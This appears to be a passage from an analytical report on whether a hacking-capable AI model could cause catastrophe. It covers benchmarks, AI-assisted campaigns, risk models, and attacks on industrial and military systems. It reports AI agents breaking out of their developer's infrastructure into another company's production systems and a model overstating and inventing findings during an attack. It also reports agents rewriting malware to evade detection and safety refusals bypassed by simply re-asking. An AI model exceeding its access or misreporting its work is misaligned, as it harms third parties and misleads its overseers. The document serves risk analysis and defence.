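The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work for the US government. Under its old name, it tested OpenAI's o1 before release, jointly with its British counterpart, AISI, using a public set of hacking tasks called Cybench (US AISI, 2024). In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Neither exercise involved Astra.

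Other researchers can examine a public test set like Cybench and rerun the tests, but a model may have seen the answers in training. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company keeps its own test set private to prevent this. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 59% figure.

OpenAI's reason for not naming the browser and the operating system will no longer apply once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have updated. The company could then name the products and publish the exploits, and any competent security researcher could check whether the exploits work and how many layers of defence they get through. This would test the claim about hardened targets more directly than another benchmark would, and researchers would not need access to Astra. To show how often the model failed, OpenAI would also have to publish its unsuccessful trials.

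## The argument from hacking ability to catastrophe

Even if OpenAI published every exploit Astra wrote, outsiders would still need a reason to think that breaking software leads to severe harm. OpenAI's framework gives that reason in one sentence, which says that exploits for all software could lead to catastrophe from "unilateral actors". These are people or groups that can act without anyone else's help or consent.

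In Astra's system card, OpenAI lists three catastrophe scenarios that its safeguards have to cover:

- Someone develops a "wormable" exploit, which spreads by itself from machine to machine, against a widely used system.
- Someone disrupts industrial control systems, other operational technology or other critical infrastructure.
- Someone carries out a major intrusion into international financial systems, with multibillion-dollar consequences.

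For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. It does not publish an estimate of how likely the scenarios are. The financial scenario could also fall well short of severe harm, since a "multibillion-dollar" loss could be $5 billion rather than hundreds of billions.

OpenAI does not spell out the steps from hacking ability to these outcomes. The argument seems to need five premises:

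1. The model can do in the field what it does in tests.
2. Someone hostile, or the model itself, can use that ability without effective safeguards.
3. Finding and exploiting flaws is what now holds attackers back.
4. Breaking into the target gives control over something that matters.
5. The damage reaches the level of severe harm before defenders recover.

### From tests to real targets

The best evidence that test results carry over to real systems comes from an accident. In *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how OpenAI's agents first got through the company's own research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which nobody had designed as a solvable test. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials that had leaked online. Brockman concluded that OpenAI had underestimated its models'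 real-world hacking ability.

The main objection is still that a success like Zero Energy doesn't prove reliability against well-defended organisations, as Peter Haigh of the NCSC pointed out. The Hugging Face incident doesn't resolve this objection, because one break-in shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't establish how often they would succeed.

### Getting hold of the ability

Brockman also gives the strongest reason to doubt that safeguards will keep the ability from attackers for long. Several companies have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, and he estimates that their hacking ability is only a few months behind the frontier. If the gap stays that short, restrictions on Astra delay attackers by months. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* states that agents can already conduct long operations by abusing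 open-weight models. Some attackers instead steal access to paid models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model.

Anthropic, however, found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period to August 2026. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access a pre-release Claude model, and all failed. This is encouraging, though Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. It is also uncertain whether access limits will hold, and they do not close the misalignment pathway.

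### What attackers have done with AI so far

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

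Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a more ambitious case. A group that Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. Their software split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, such as scanning a server or checking a password, and gave them to many copies of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

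Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. They relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can replace much of the labour of an attack, but it is not evidence that AI gave the group exploits it could not have found elsewhere.

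In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69% had Claude help develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share of users the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

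The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show more autonomy. The activist with the stolen keys pursued 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A Russian espionage group used agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until they no longer recognised it. A Chinese-speaking group had agents analyse network equipment software around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Yet Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

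### Whether a lack of exploits holds attackers back

Anthropic argues that shortages of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them have limited hacking in the past. A model that can write an exploit and carry out the attack eases both shortages.

One objection is that attackers already have more ways in than they use. Most of the methods in Anthropic's September report were familiar, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access). In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that attackers do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm. Baker meant this as a warning, but it also implies that most attackers are not waiting for exploits like those Astra writes.

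A formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, helps to show when better exploits matter. An attacker who can enter either by phishing or by exploiting a flaw fails only if both methods fail. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − chance that phishing works) × (1 − chance that the exploit works).

Suppose phishing works 60% of the time against a poorly defended company. Raising the chance of a working exploit from 10% to 90% then raises the chance of getting in by either method from 64% to 96%. Against a hardened target, where phishing works only 1% of the time, the same improvement raises the chance from about 11% to 90%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the reply is strong for ordinary crime and much weaker for the hardened systems in the Critical definition.

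Some sceptics would say that attackers are held back by a lack of motive, patience or knowledge of the target. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer made a related argument in 2021, before capable AI agents existed. He held that covert cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so an attacker who wants to do more damage usually has to work more slowly or accept less control over the result. AI may loosen this constraint. Agents can do tedious work that would try a human attacker's patience, and Anthropic reports that AI has made unfamiliar and obscure systems much easier for attackers to understand.

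The objection that most capable attackers have no motive to cause a catastrophe is harder to dismiss, since most criminals want money and a state that caused a disaster would have to fear retaliation. But OpenAI's concern is with lone actors, and as hacking ability becomes easier to acquire, more people will have it who are neither seeking money nor constrained by fear of retaliation. If one in a thousand capable groups wanted mass destruction, there would be an average of 0.1 such groups among 100 capable groups and ten among 10,000.

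### Scale and cost

Automation also changes which attacks are worth making. According to Anthropic, it cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the possible payoff about the same. For example, an attack with a 10% chance of earning $200,000 is worth $20,000 on average. A criminal would lose money on it if it cost $50,000 to run, but would profit if it cost $5,000. It therefore becomes worthwhile to attack victims who were once too small or too much trouble.

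This is closer to the danger behind OpenAI's High threshold than to the one behind Critical, but volume alone could still cause a great deal of harm. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including spending on defence, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 40% increase would cost another $200 billion a year, even if no single attack were a disaster. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not specify whether the damage has to come from one event.

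### What a break-in gives the attacker

Control over computers is often concentrated, which is the best reason to expect a break-in to matter. A few administrator accounts may govern thousands of machines, and one supplier may hold the data of many customers. According to Anthropic's September report, a suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters breached one software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Other operators, inside an energy company's network, claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-vehicle chargers in people's homes.

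However, most recorded attacks gave the attacker information rather than control over anything dangerous. Guru and colleagues found that actions in the "impact" category, which covers disrupting or destroying systems and data, made up only 2.8% of the activity they observed. That figure reflects what attackers wanted as well as what they could do, so it doesn't show that destructive attacks are difficult. Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and harm are separate matters, because people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises. A model that becomes better at breaking in by itself does not necessarily become better at causing damage once inside. Physically affecting a plant or controlling a weapon would require further steps beyond a browser exploit.

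### NotPetya and the severe-harm line

NotPetya, often called the costliest cyberattack on record, resembled the self-spreading exploit in OpenAI's scenario. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself through company networks, made computers unusable, and stopped work at multinational firms such as the shipping company Maersk. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, an attack would have to do about 20 times as much damage as NotPetya to count as severe harm on economic grounds. No known cyberattack has killed thousands of people either.

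Part of the reason is that victims can recover. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days. To cause severe harm, an attacker has to destroy something that takes much longer to replace, or hit so many organisations at once that they compete for the same specialists and equipment.

Still, a similar attack could do more damage than NotPetya did. NotPetya entered through software used mainly by companies that did business in Ukraine. It also relied partly on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about three months earlier, so machines with the patch had some protection. A worm that used a zero-day in a system common to most of the world's companies would have neither limit. An attack of this kind is probably the most plausible route from Astra's demonstrated ability to severe economic harm, because it depends more on the quality of the exploit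 than on detailed knowledge of each victim.

### The race between patching and exploitation

Whether defenders could stop such an attack depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Brockman thinks AI may come to favour defenders. OpenAI is training its models to write more secure code, and models that are good at mathematics could prove that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw, which has been too laborious for people to do widely. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one good patch protects everyone who installs it.

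But installing a patch can take much longer than writing one. Suppose an organisation needs 30 days to install each patch. If attackers need 20 days to work out an exploit from the patch, they have ten days to use it, but if a model cuts those 20 days to one, they have 29. Faster discovery by defenders can even make matters worse for this organisation, because every extra patch shows attackers another flaw. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk, and many of these cannot easily take their systems offline to update them.

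Defenders who rely on detection have a similar problem. The Russian group's agents rewrote malware as soon as a security product recognised it, so each new detection did little to hinder the group. Some of the breaches in the same report went from first access to bulk theft or full control within a few hours, too fast for a security team that reviews its alerts the next morning.

Brockman is optimistic mainly about a future in which defenders have rebuilt much of their software, and he warns that organisations have to act within months. The argument for catastrophe is therefore strongest while attackers can find old flaws faster than slow organisations can fix them, and it weakens if defenders get through that period.

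### How quantitative risk models work

Researchers have tried to put numbers on this kind of argument. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Two of the nine involve sabotage of infrastructure. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

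As a hypothetical example, if 100 groups each attempted ten attacks a year, and each attempt had a 5% chance of causing $1 million in damage, the expected loss would be $50 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss would be $200 million.

The researchers first estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using past incidents and expert advice. They divide the attack into stages, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network, and estimate the chance that each stage succeeds if the previous one did. They multiply these to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and recalculates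 the loss to produce a spread of possible results. The researchers record which quantities depend on which in a Bayesian network, a technique that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses.

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. They describe the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and the rest came from language models simulating experts. Where the researchers could compare the two, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the models' estimates.

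These risk models are better suited to ordinary crime than to catastrophe. Murray and colleagues assume the premise about safeguards, because they give attackers complete access to an AI model's dangerous abilities. Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation. They let AI increase the number of attacks and the chance of success, but their main calculations keep the damage per success fixed. Their method can therefore represent many more attacks of a familiar size, but not a change from a $10 billion attack to a $200 billion one. They also describe their inputs as illustrative.

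Surveys can cover catastrophes that have no precedent, but they rely on opinions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, each of whom rated the risks within their expertise. On average, they gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, or 12% if governments and organisations took pragmatic precautions. The category includes biological and nuclear weapons, so the share due to hacking is unknown. The definition of catastrophe also differed from OpenAI's, with a lower threshold for financial losses (above $100 billion) and a far higher one for deaths (above one million).

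### Multiplying the premises

A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. The numbers here are made up and are not a forecast. Take a campaign by a hostile group that already has a capable model without safeguards, and suppose that:

- the model works against real targets with probability 0.5;
- if so, its exploits get the group into a place it could not otherwise have reached with probability 0.3;
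- if so, that gives the group control over something that matters with probability 0.2;
- if so, the damage becomes severe before defenders recover with probability 0.1.

The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%. Over 20 independent campaigns, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. The total risk can therefore be too high to ignore even if any given campaign will almost certainly fail.

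However, the campaigns may not be independent, because some of the uncertainty is about facts that all the campaigns share rather than luck in a particular attack. Suppose the last two probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1, describe uncertainty about whether such damage is possible at all. Then there is a 2% chance that it is possible. If it is, each campaign has a 15% chance of success, and at least one of 20 campaigns would almost certainly succeed. The overall chance of a catastrophe falls from about 6% to about 1.9%, but the expected number of catastrophes stays at 0.06 because if one happened, several more would probably follow.

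Campaigns also affect one another. Defenders may fix a flaw after a failed attack, which lowers the next group's chances of success. If an attack succeeds, other groups can copy its method. Groups that use the same model may find the same flaws, so a single patch could stop many of them, but all of them could get in through a flaw that defenders miss.

The steps within a campaign can be linked too. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. Multiplying the average success rate of 50% for each step gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true chance is 41%, because the groups that pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages. This omission can understate the risk from each campaign, whereas ignoring links between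 campaigns can overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

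## Attacks on industrial control systems

OpenAI's catastrophe scenarios for Astra include disrupting industrial control systems, the equipment that runs machinery in power stations, waterworks and factories. Such an attack could hurt people directly, whereas most cyberattacks only steal or destroy information. But the attacker has to do more than break into a network, and AI helps with some parts of the attack much more than others.

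### How control systems run a plant

Engineers call the computers that run physical processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office information technology (IT). In a water tank whose level must stay within a set range, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that runs the same short program many times a second. If the level is too low, the program starts a pump. The energy, water and agricultural industries rely on such controllers, as Greig notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026).

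Operators watch the readings on screens in a control room, where they can also stop the pump or set a new target level. Engineers change the controller's program from separate workstations. Dangerous plants also have a safety system with its own sensors and controllers, which shuts the process down under conditions such as excessive pressure, regardless of what the main controllers are doing. Some protections are purely mechanical. For example, software cannot stop a spring-loaded relief valve from opening at its set pressure.

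Companies once kept many plant networks isolated, but later connected them to office networks so that managers could see production figures and suppliers could service equipment remotely. *A Sandbox for Industrial Control Systems (security)* (Meghadio Gonzeu and Nkom Takeu, 2025) attributes the growing exposure of control systems to these connections and to the age of the equipment. Careful companies use segmentation, which means placing firewalls between the two networks and letting only a few kinds of traffic through. Other companies have controllers that anyone can reach from the internet.

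### Why an office break-in is seldom enough

An intruder in the office network first has to find the plant network and get past the segmentation between the two. The plant's equipment may come from several makers and several decades, so an exploit for one controller can be useless against another.

Much of this equipment has little built-in security. Many older controllers accept commands from any device that can connect to them, so an intruder who reaches one may not need an exploit. The hard part is knowing which command to send. An intruder may see that valve 14 is closed, but still has to learn which pipe it is on, what would happen if it opened, and whether the operators or the safety system would intervene first. Staff who lose their control screens can often run the plant by hand while engineers repair the computers, which limits how long the disruption lasts.

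Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that most attackers don't know how to damage industrial plants. Of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations that Kaspersky listed for the second quarter of 2026, only a handful reached the machinery. In one of these, an intruder at an Israeli food producer understood refrigeration well enough to flood the compressors with liquid and destroy them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the same quarter, the security company Darktrace analysed ZionSiphon, a program written to sabotage Israeli water plants. It deleted itself because of a coding mistake, and its developers had barely begun the part meant to interfere with water treatment.

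### What earlier attacks took

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of software causing physical damage. It altered the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Independent analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

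Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows, but breaking into Windows was only part of the work. The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting support staff. It also concluded that they would have needed the plant's schematics and a copy of its equipment to test on. Iran still replaced the damaged centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in 2013 that the complexity of such attacks favoured strong states over weak ones.

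States had been working on this kind of sabotage for some time. Help Net Security describes a program called fast16, with core parts dating from 2005, that corrupted the results of engineering simulations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons. Its developers had to understand weapon design as well as software.

The first known blackout caused by hackers happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Attackers entered the networks of three regional electricity companies through malicious email attachments and spent at least six months there. They stole passwords, studied the control systems, and used the companies' remote-control software to cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending staff to switch the equipment by hand, but they had to run parts of the network with damaged control systems for months.

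A year later, the same Russian military group attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv with software that could operate the switches automatically. This attack was technically more ambitious than the first but had a smaller effect, cutting power for about an hour. The industrial security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment, apparently so that restoring power would damage the grid, but had failed because of errors in the attack.

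In 2017, the Triton malware targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It could replace the instructions in the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The attack failed because the changes triggered the safety system's fail-safe, which stopped the plant. According to Schwarz, in *ICS Firing Range*, the attackers could make changes only because someone had left a physical key on the controller in its programming position. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack, which they said had caused two emergency shutdowns.

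In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they identified as sponsored by the Chinese state, had entered the IT networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases the group had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt OT in a future crisis. It mostly used stolen accounts and tools already on the machines, so its activity was hard to tell apart from ordinary administration. One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where Dragos found that the intruders had stayed for more than 300 days and collected information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

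All of these attackers had state backing and needed months or years, but they spent only some of that time on exploits. The 2015 attackers mainly used stolen passwords and the operators' own software, and the Triton attackers had already reached the safety controllers when their plan failed. A model that wrote perfect exploits would have saved them some effort, but it would not by itself have let them predict how the plant would react.

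### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower cyber range simulates an attack on a power plant's control software. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model must get through an ordinary IT network before it reaches the industrial part.

In AISI's first published tests, in March 2026, the best models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. In April Mythos Preview also failed to complete the attack. AISI said the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking OT. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave this version to its partners.

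The improvement came within weeks, from a new version of the same model. AISI notes that such updates can noticeably change what the best models can do, so a test of one version can soon be out of date. However, ten runs are too few to estimate the new version's success rate precisely.

AISI's announcement does not explain how the three successful runs got past the IT sections or what they did once they reached the controls. Like The Last Ones, the range has no active defenders. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts design its older ranges as chains of flaws that lead from one step to the next. A model that reaches the end has shown that it can find an existing route into industrial software, but not that it could work out how to damage an unfamiliar plant, which is where the Triton attackers went wrong.

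AISI appears not to have published a Cooling Tower result for Astra. Astra did solve the harder Zero Energy range, but that range simulates a research company, so there is little public evidence of what Astra could do to an industrial target.

### AI-assisted attempts on utilities

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies with the help of Claude and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack on the utility from more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

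The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems, identified its purpose and classed it as a valuable target. It then read the supplier's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the industrial systems.

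The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and had no real knowledge of them. Claude identified the server as important within hours of the break-in, and Dragos thinks a person working by hand would usually have needed much longer. Claude also wrote the main attack program, 17,000 lines long, and improved it during the intrusion, but the program's 49 modules used publicly known techniques. Dragos concluded that current models provide no new ability specific to industrial systems, but make those systems easier to notice for attackers already in the office network.

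Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends such monitoring in the same article, so it has some interest in raising the alarm. That makes its more modest conclusions easier to believe. It criticises the hype about AI agents that could bring down infrastructure by themselves, and says it has not seen attackers with that ability.

OpenAI's model, GPT-4.1, played a smaller part. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, that the attacker had used the model to analyse and summarise stolen material, work that also has legitimate uses, and that the company had banned the accounts involved. Such misuse is hard to detect by checking one request at a time, because a request to summarise documents looks much the same whether or not they were stolen.

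*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published in August 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes a wider campaign. Attackers were looking for Siemens controllers that were reachable from the internet and either out of date or badly protected. The flaws were already known. The attackers used AI to write scripts that could read from and write to the controllers, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

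The agencies say AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to produce such tools. They think the attackers were mostly exploring targets, testing their methods and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise describes the activity as reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. An attacker who can write to a controller may be close to causing damage, but the agencies reported no cases of damage from such access.

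The advisory does not name the attackers. Infosecurity Magazine infers in *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* that these attacks are probably linked to attacks on water systems in several American states that summer. Jones reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026) that groups linked to Iran are suspected of the attacks on the water systems. The inferred link does not establish that AI was used against the water systems.

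*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Claude could help develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. This supports the agencies' claim about skill, though help with attacking a controller does not give an attacker knowledge of the plant it controls.

### Whether knowledge of the plant still protects it

Some specialists think the need to understand the particular industrial process will remain the main obstacle for attackers. The history of such attacks supports this view, as does the failure in Monterrey, where the model found the way in but could not get through. Help Net Security agrees about the history but interprets Monterrey differently. It argues that the model's recognition of the industrial server is exactly the ability attackers have lacked, and that this gap is now beginning to close.

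Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of knowledge as one. General engineering knowledge, such as how a refrigeration cycle works or what a certain controller does, is in textbooks and manuals. Models are trained on much of this material and can explain it to anyone. ZionSiphon's developers would probably have benefited from such help, and a capable model would probably also have caught the mistake that made their program delete itself. If attackers fail mainly because they lack this kind of knowledge or program poorly, these obstacles are already disappearing.

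The other kind is knowledge of one plant: which valve is on which pipe, which alarms the operators ignore, and what engineers changed without updating the drawings. No model can have learned this from public sources. An intruder has to steal the documents or watch the plant at work, as Volt Typhoon and the attackers in Ukraine did. AI can speed this up by reading thousands of stolen files and picking out the few that describe the process. The Monterrey attacker used GPT-4.1 in a similar way on stolen government data. Searching files will still miss whatever the plant's staff know but haven't written down.

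Rehearsal is also harder, because an AI agent can practise on a private copy of software but has no such copy of the plant. An attacker can buy a controller to practise on, and the agencies report testing against particular controller models, but hardly anyone can buy a copy of a whole refinery. A failed attempt on the real plant may trip the safety system and alert the staff, as happened with Triton. Stuxnet's developers apparently built a replica, which a state can afford but a lone attacker usually cannot. A good computer simulation might serve instead, but the attacker would need accurate data about the plant to build it.

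The need for process knowledge therefore seems to protect plants well against precise damage, such as destroying a particular machine while the operators suspect nothing, but less well against crude disruption. An intruder who only wants to stop a plant can erase the controllers' programs or lock the operators out without understanding much about the process. Ransomware on office computers can also halt operations if the company shuts them down as a precaution, as the American fuel pipeline operator Colonial did in 2021.

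### Small utilities and models below Critical

OpenAI's Critical definition concerns hardened targets, but many utilities are not hardened. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes John Watters, the head of a security company, as saying that a typical water utility has no OT security team and one IT person who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. The agencies' advice to install patches, separate networks and monitor traffic is sound, but that person may not have time to follow it.

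Some attacks on industrial control systems need no exploit. According to Help Net Security, a group that American agencies believe to be linked to Iran has been connecting to exposed controllers since at least March 2026 with the manufacturers' own configuration software. In some cases it changed the data on operators' screens. A model's skill at writing zero-day exploits doesn't matter for this kind of attack, but AI can increase the number of attacks, because an agent can find exposed devices, read the manual for each type and adapt a script far faster than a person can. This makes the variety of equipment, which used to slow attackers down, less of an obstacle.

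AISI's tests also suggest that a model well below Critical can be dangerous to weakly defended organisations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which its developer planned to release as an open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading American models managed 20. That is far from Critical by any reading of OpenAI's definition. Yet AISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to.

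Safeguards on Astra would not prevent such attacks. In a comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again. At list prices, a long run on a simulated company network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

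If a victim only partly cleans up after a break-in, a later attacker may be able to build on it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used the progress a different model had already made in the same system, which saved time and money. A utility with one IT person is probably more likely than a bank to miss something an intruder left behind.

It is much less clear that attacks on small utilities could add up to severe harm in OpenAI's sense. In an invented example, an attacker disrupts 1,000 water utilities, each serving 5,000 people, for a week, at a cost of $100 per person per day. The total would be $3.5 billion, and reaching $200 billion would take about 57 times as much damage. Mass deaths would require the water to become dangerous in many places at once without staff or their routine tests detecting it.

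An attack on a large power grid is a more plausible way to cause damage on that scale. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge described a hypothetical attack that damaged 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cut off power to 93 million people. They put the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Computer commands alone can destroy a generator, as engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed with a diesel generator in 2007. Damaging 50 at once would be much harder, because the attacker would need access to many sites, detailed knowledge of the generators and a way past their protective equipment, and the attack would have to work nearly everywhere before anyone responded.

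Large American power companies also face binding security standards. Rules for water utilities are much looser, although Jones reports growing support for stricter oversight after the summer's attacks. So the targets where an attack could cause severe harm are mostly harder to enter, though a large company can still be badly protected. Critical ability could matter for these targets, because a model that finds zero-days in firewalls and remote-access software might break into networks that a weaker model could not. For the small utilities, the most useful measure is to make sure that nobody can reach their controllers from the internet, as the agencies advise every owner to do. This costs little and does not depend on any AI developer.

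## Attacks on military systems

Many military systems can't be reached from the internet, a protection that small utilities lack. But OpenAI doesn't specify which military systems it means in its reason for the Critical threshold. They could range from a supplier's email server to the links that carry nuclear orders, and the difficulty of an attack and the damage it could do vary enormously.

### Office networks, contractors and logistics

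Armed forces do much of their daily work on computers that run the same operating systems and browsers that large companies use, so Astra's known exploits are most relevant to these computers. An intruder could steal plans or disrupt a headquarters' work. Contractors also keep weapon designs on their own networks.

The US military moves much of its cargo on commercial ships and aircraft, and its bases depend on civilian power and water. In 2014 a Senate committee reported that hackers tied to China had broken into the networks of transport contractors at least 20 times in one year. The military command responsible for transport had learned of only two of the break-ins. An attack that shut down a shipping company, as NotPetya did to Maersk, could delay a deployment. The delay could matter a great deal in a war, but it would seldom cause severe harm by itself, because people can reroute cargo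 and keep records on paper.

Armed forces keep secret information on separate networks with no internet connection. This isolation sometimes fails, as it did in 2008, when malicious software entered a classified US network after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. Isolation is still a serious obstacle to an attacker who relies on Astra, which runs on OpenAI's servers, because the attacker can't use the model to monitor malware inside the isolated network or correct its mistakes. An attacker could in principle bring an open-weight model into the network instead, but the most capable ones need far more computing power than an office machine has.

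### Weapons with embedded software

Modern aircraft, ships and missiles contain many small computers that run their engines, sensors and weapons. An attacker who tampered with these could make a weapon fail in combat or show its crew false readings. The attacker first needs a way in, perhaps through a radio link, a maintenance laptop or a supplier's software update. They also have to understand unusual hardware with a classified design, and they usually can't get a copy to practise on.

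The best public evidence on how well these obstacles work comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress and first reviewed the subject in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), Pentagon testers had routinely found mission-threatening flaws in most of the systems under development between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. In another, the testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

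The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* quotes a passage about officials who were confident in their systems but could support this only with a list of security controls, not test results. Testers had routinely defeated such controls where programmes had implemented them poorly.

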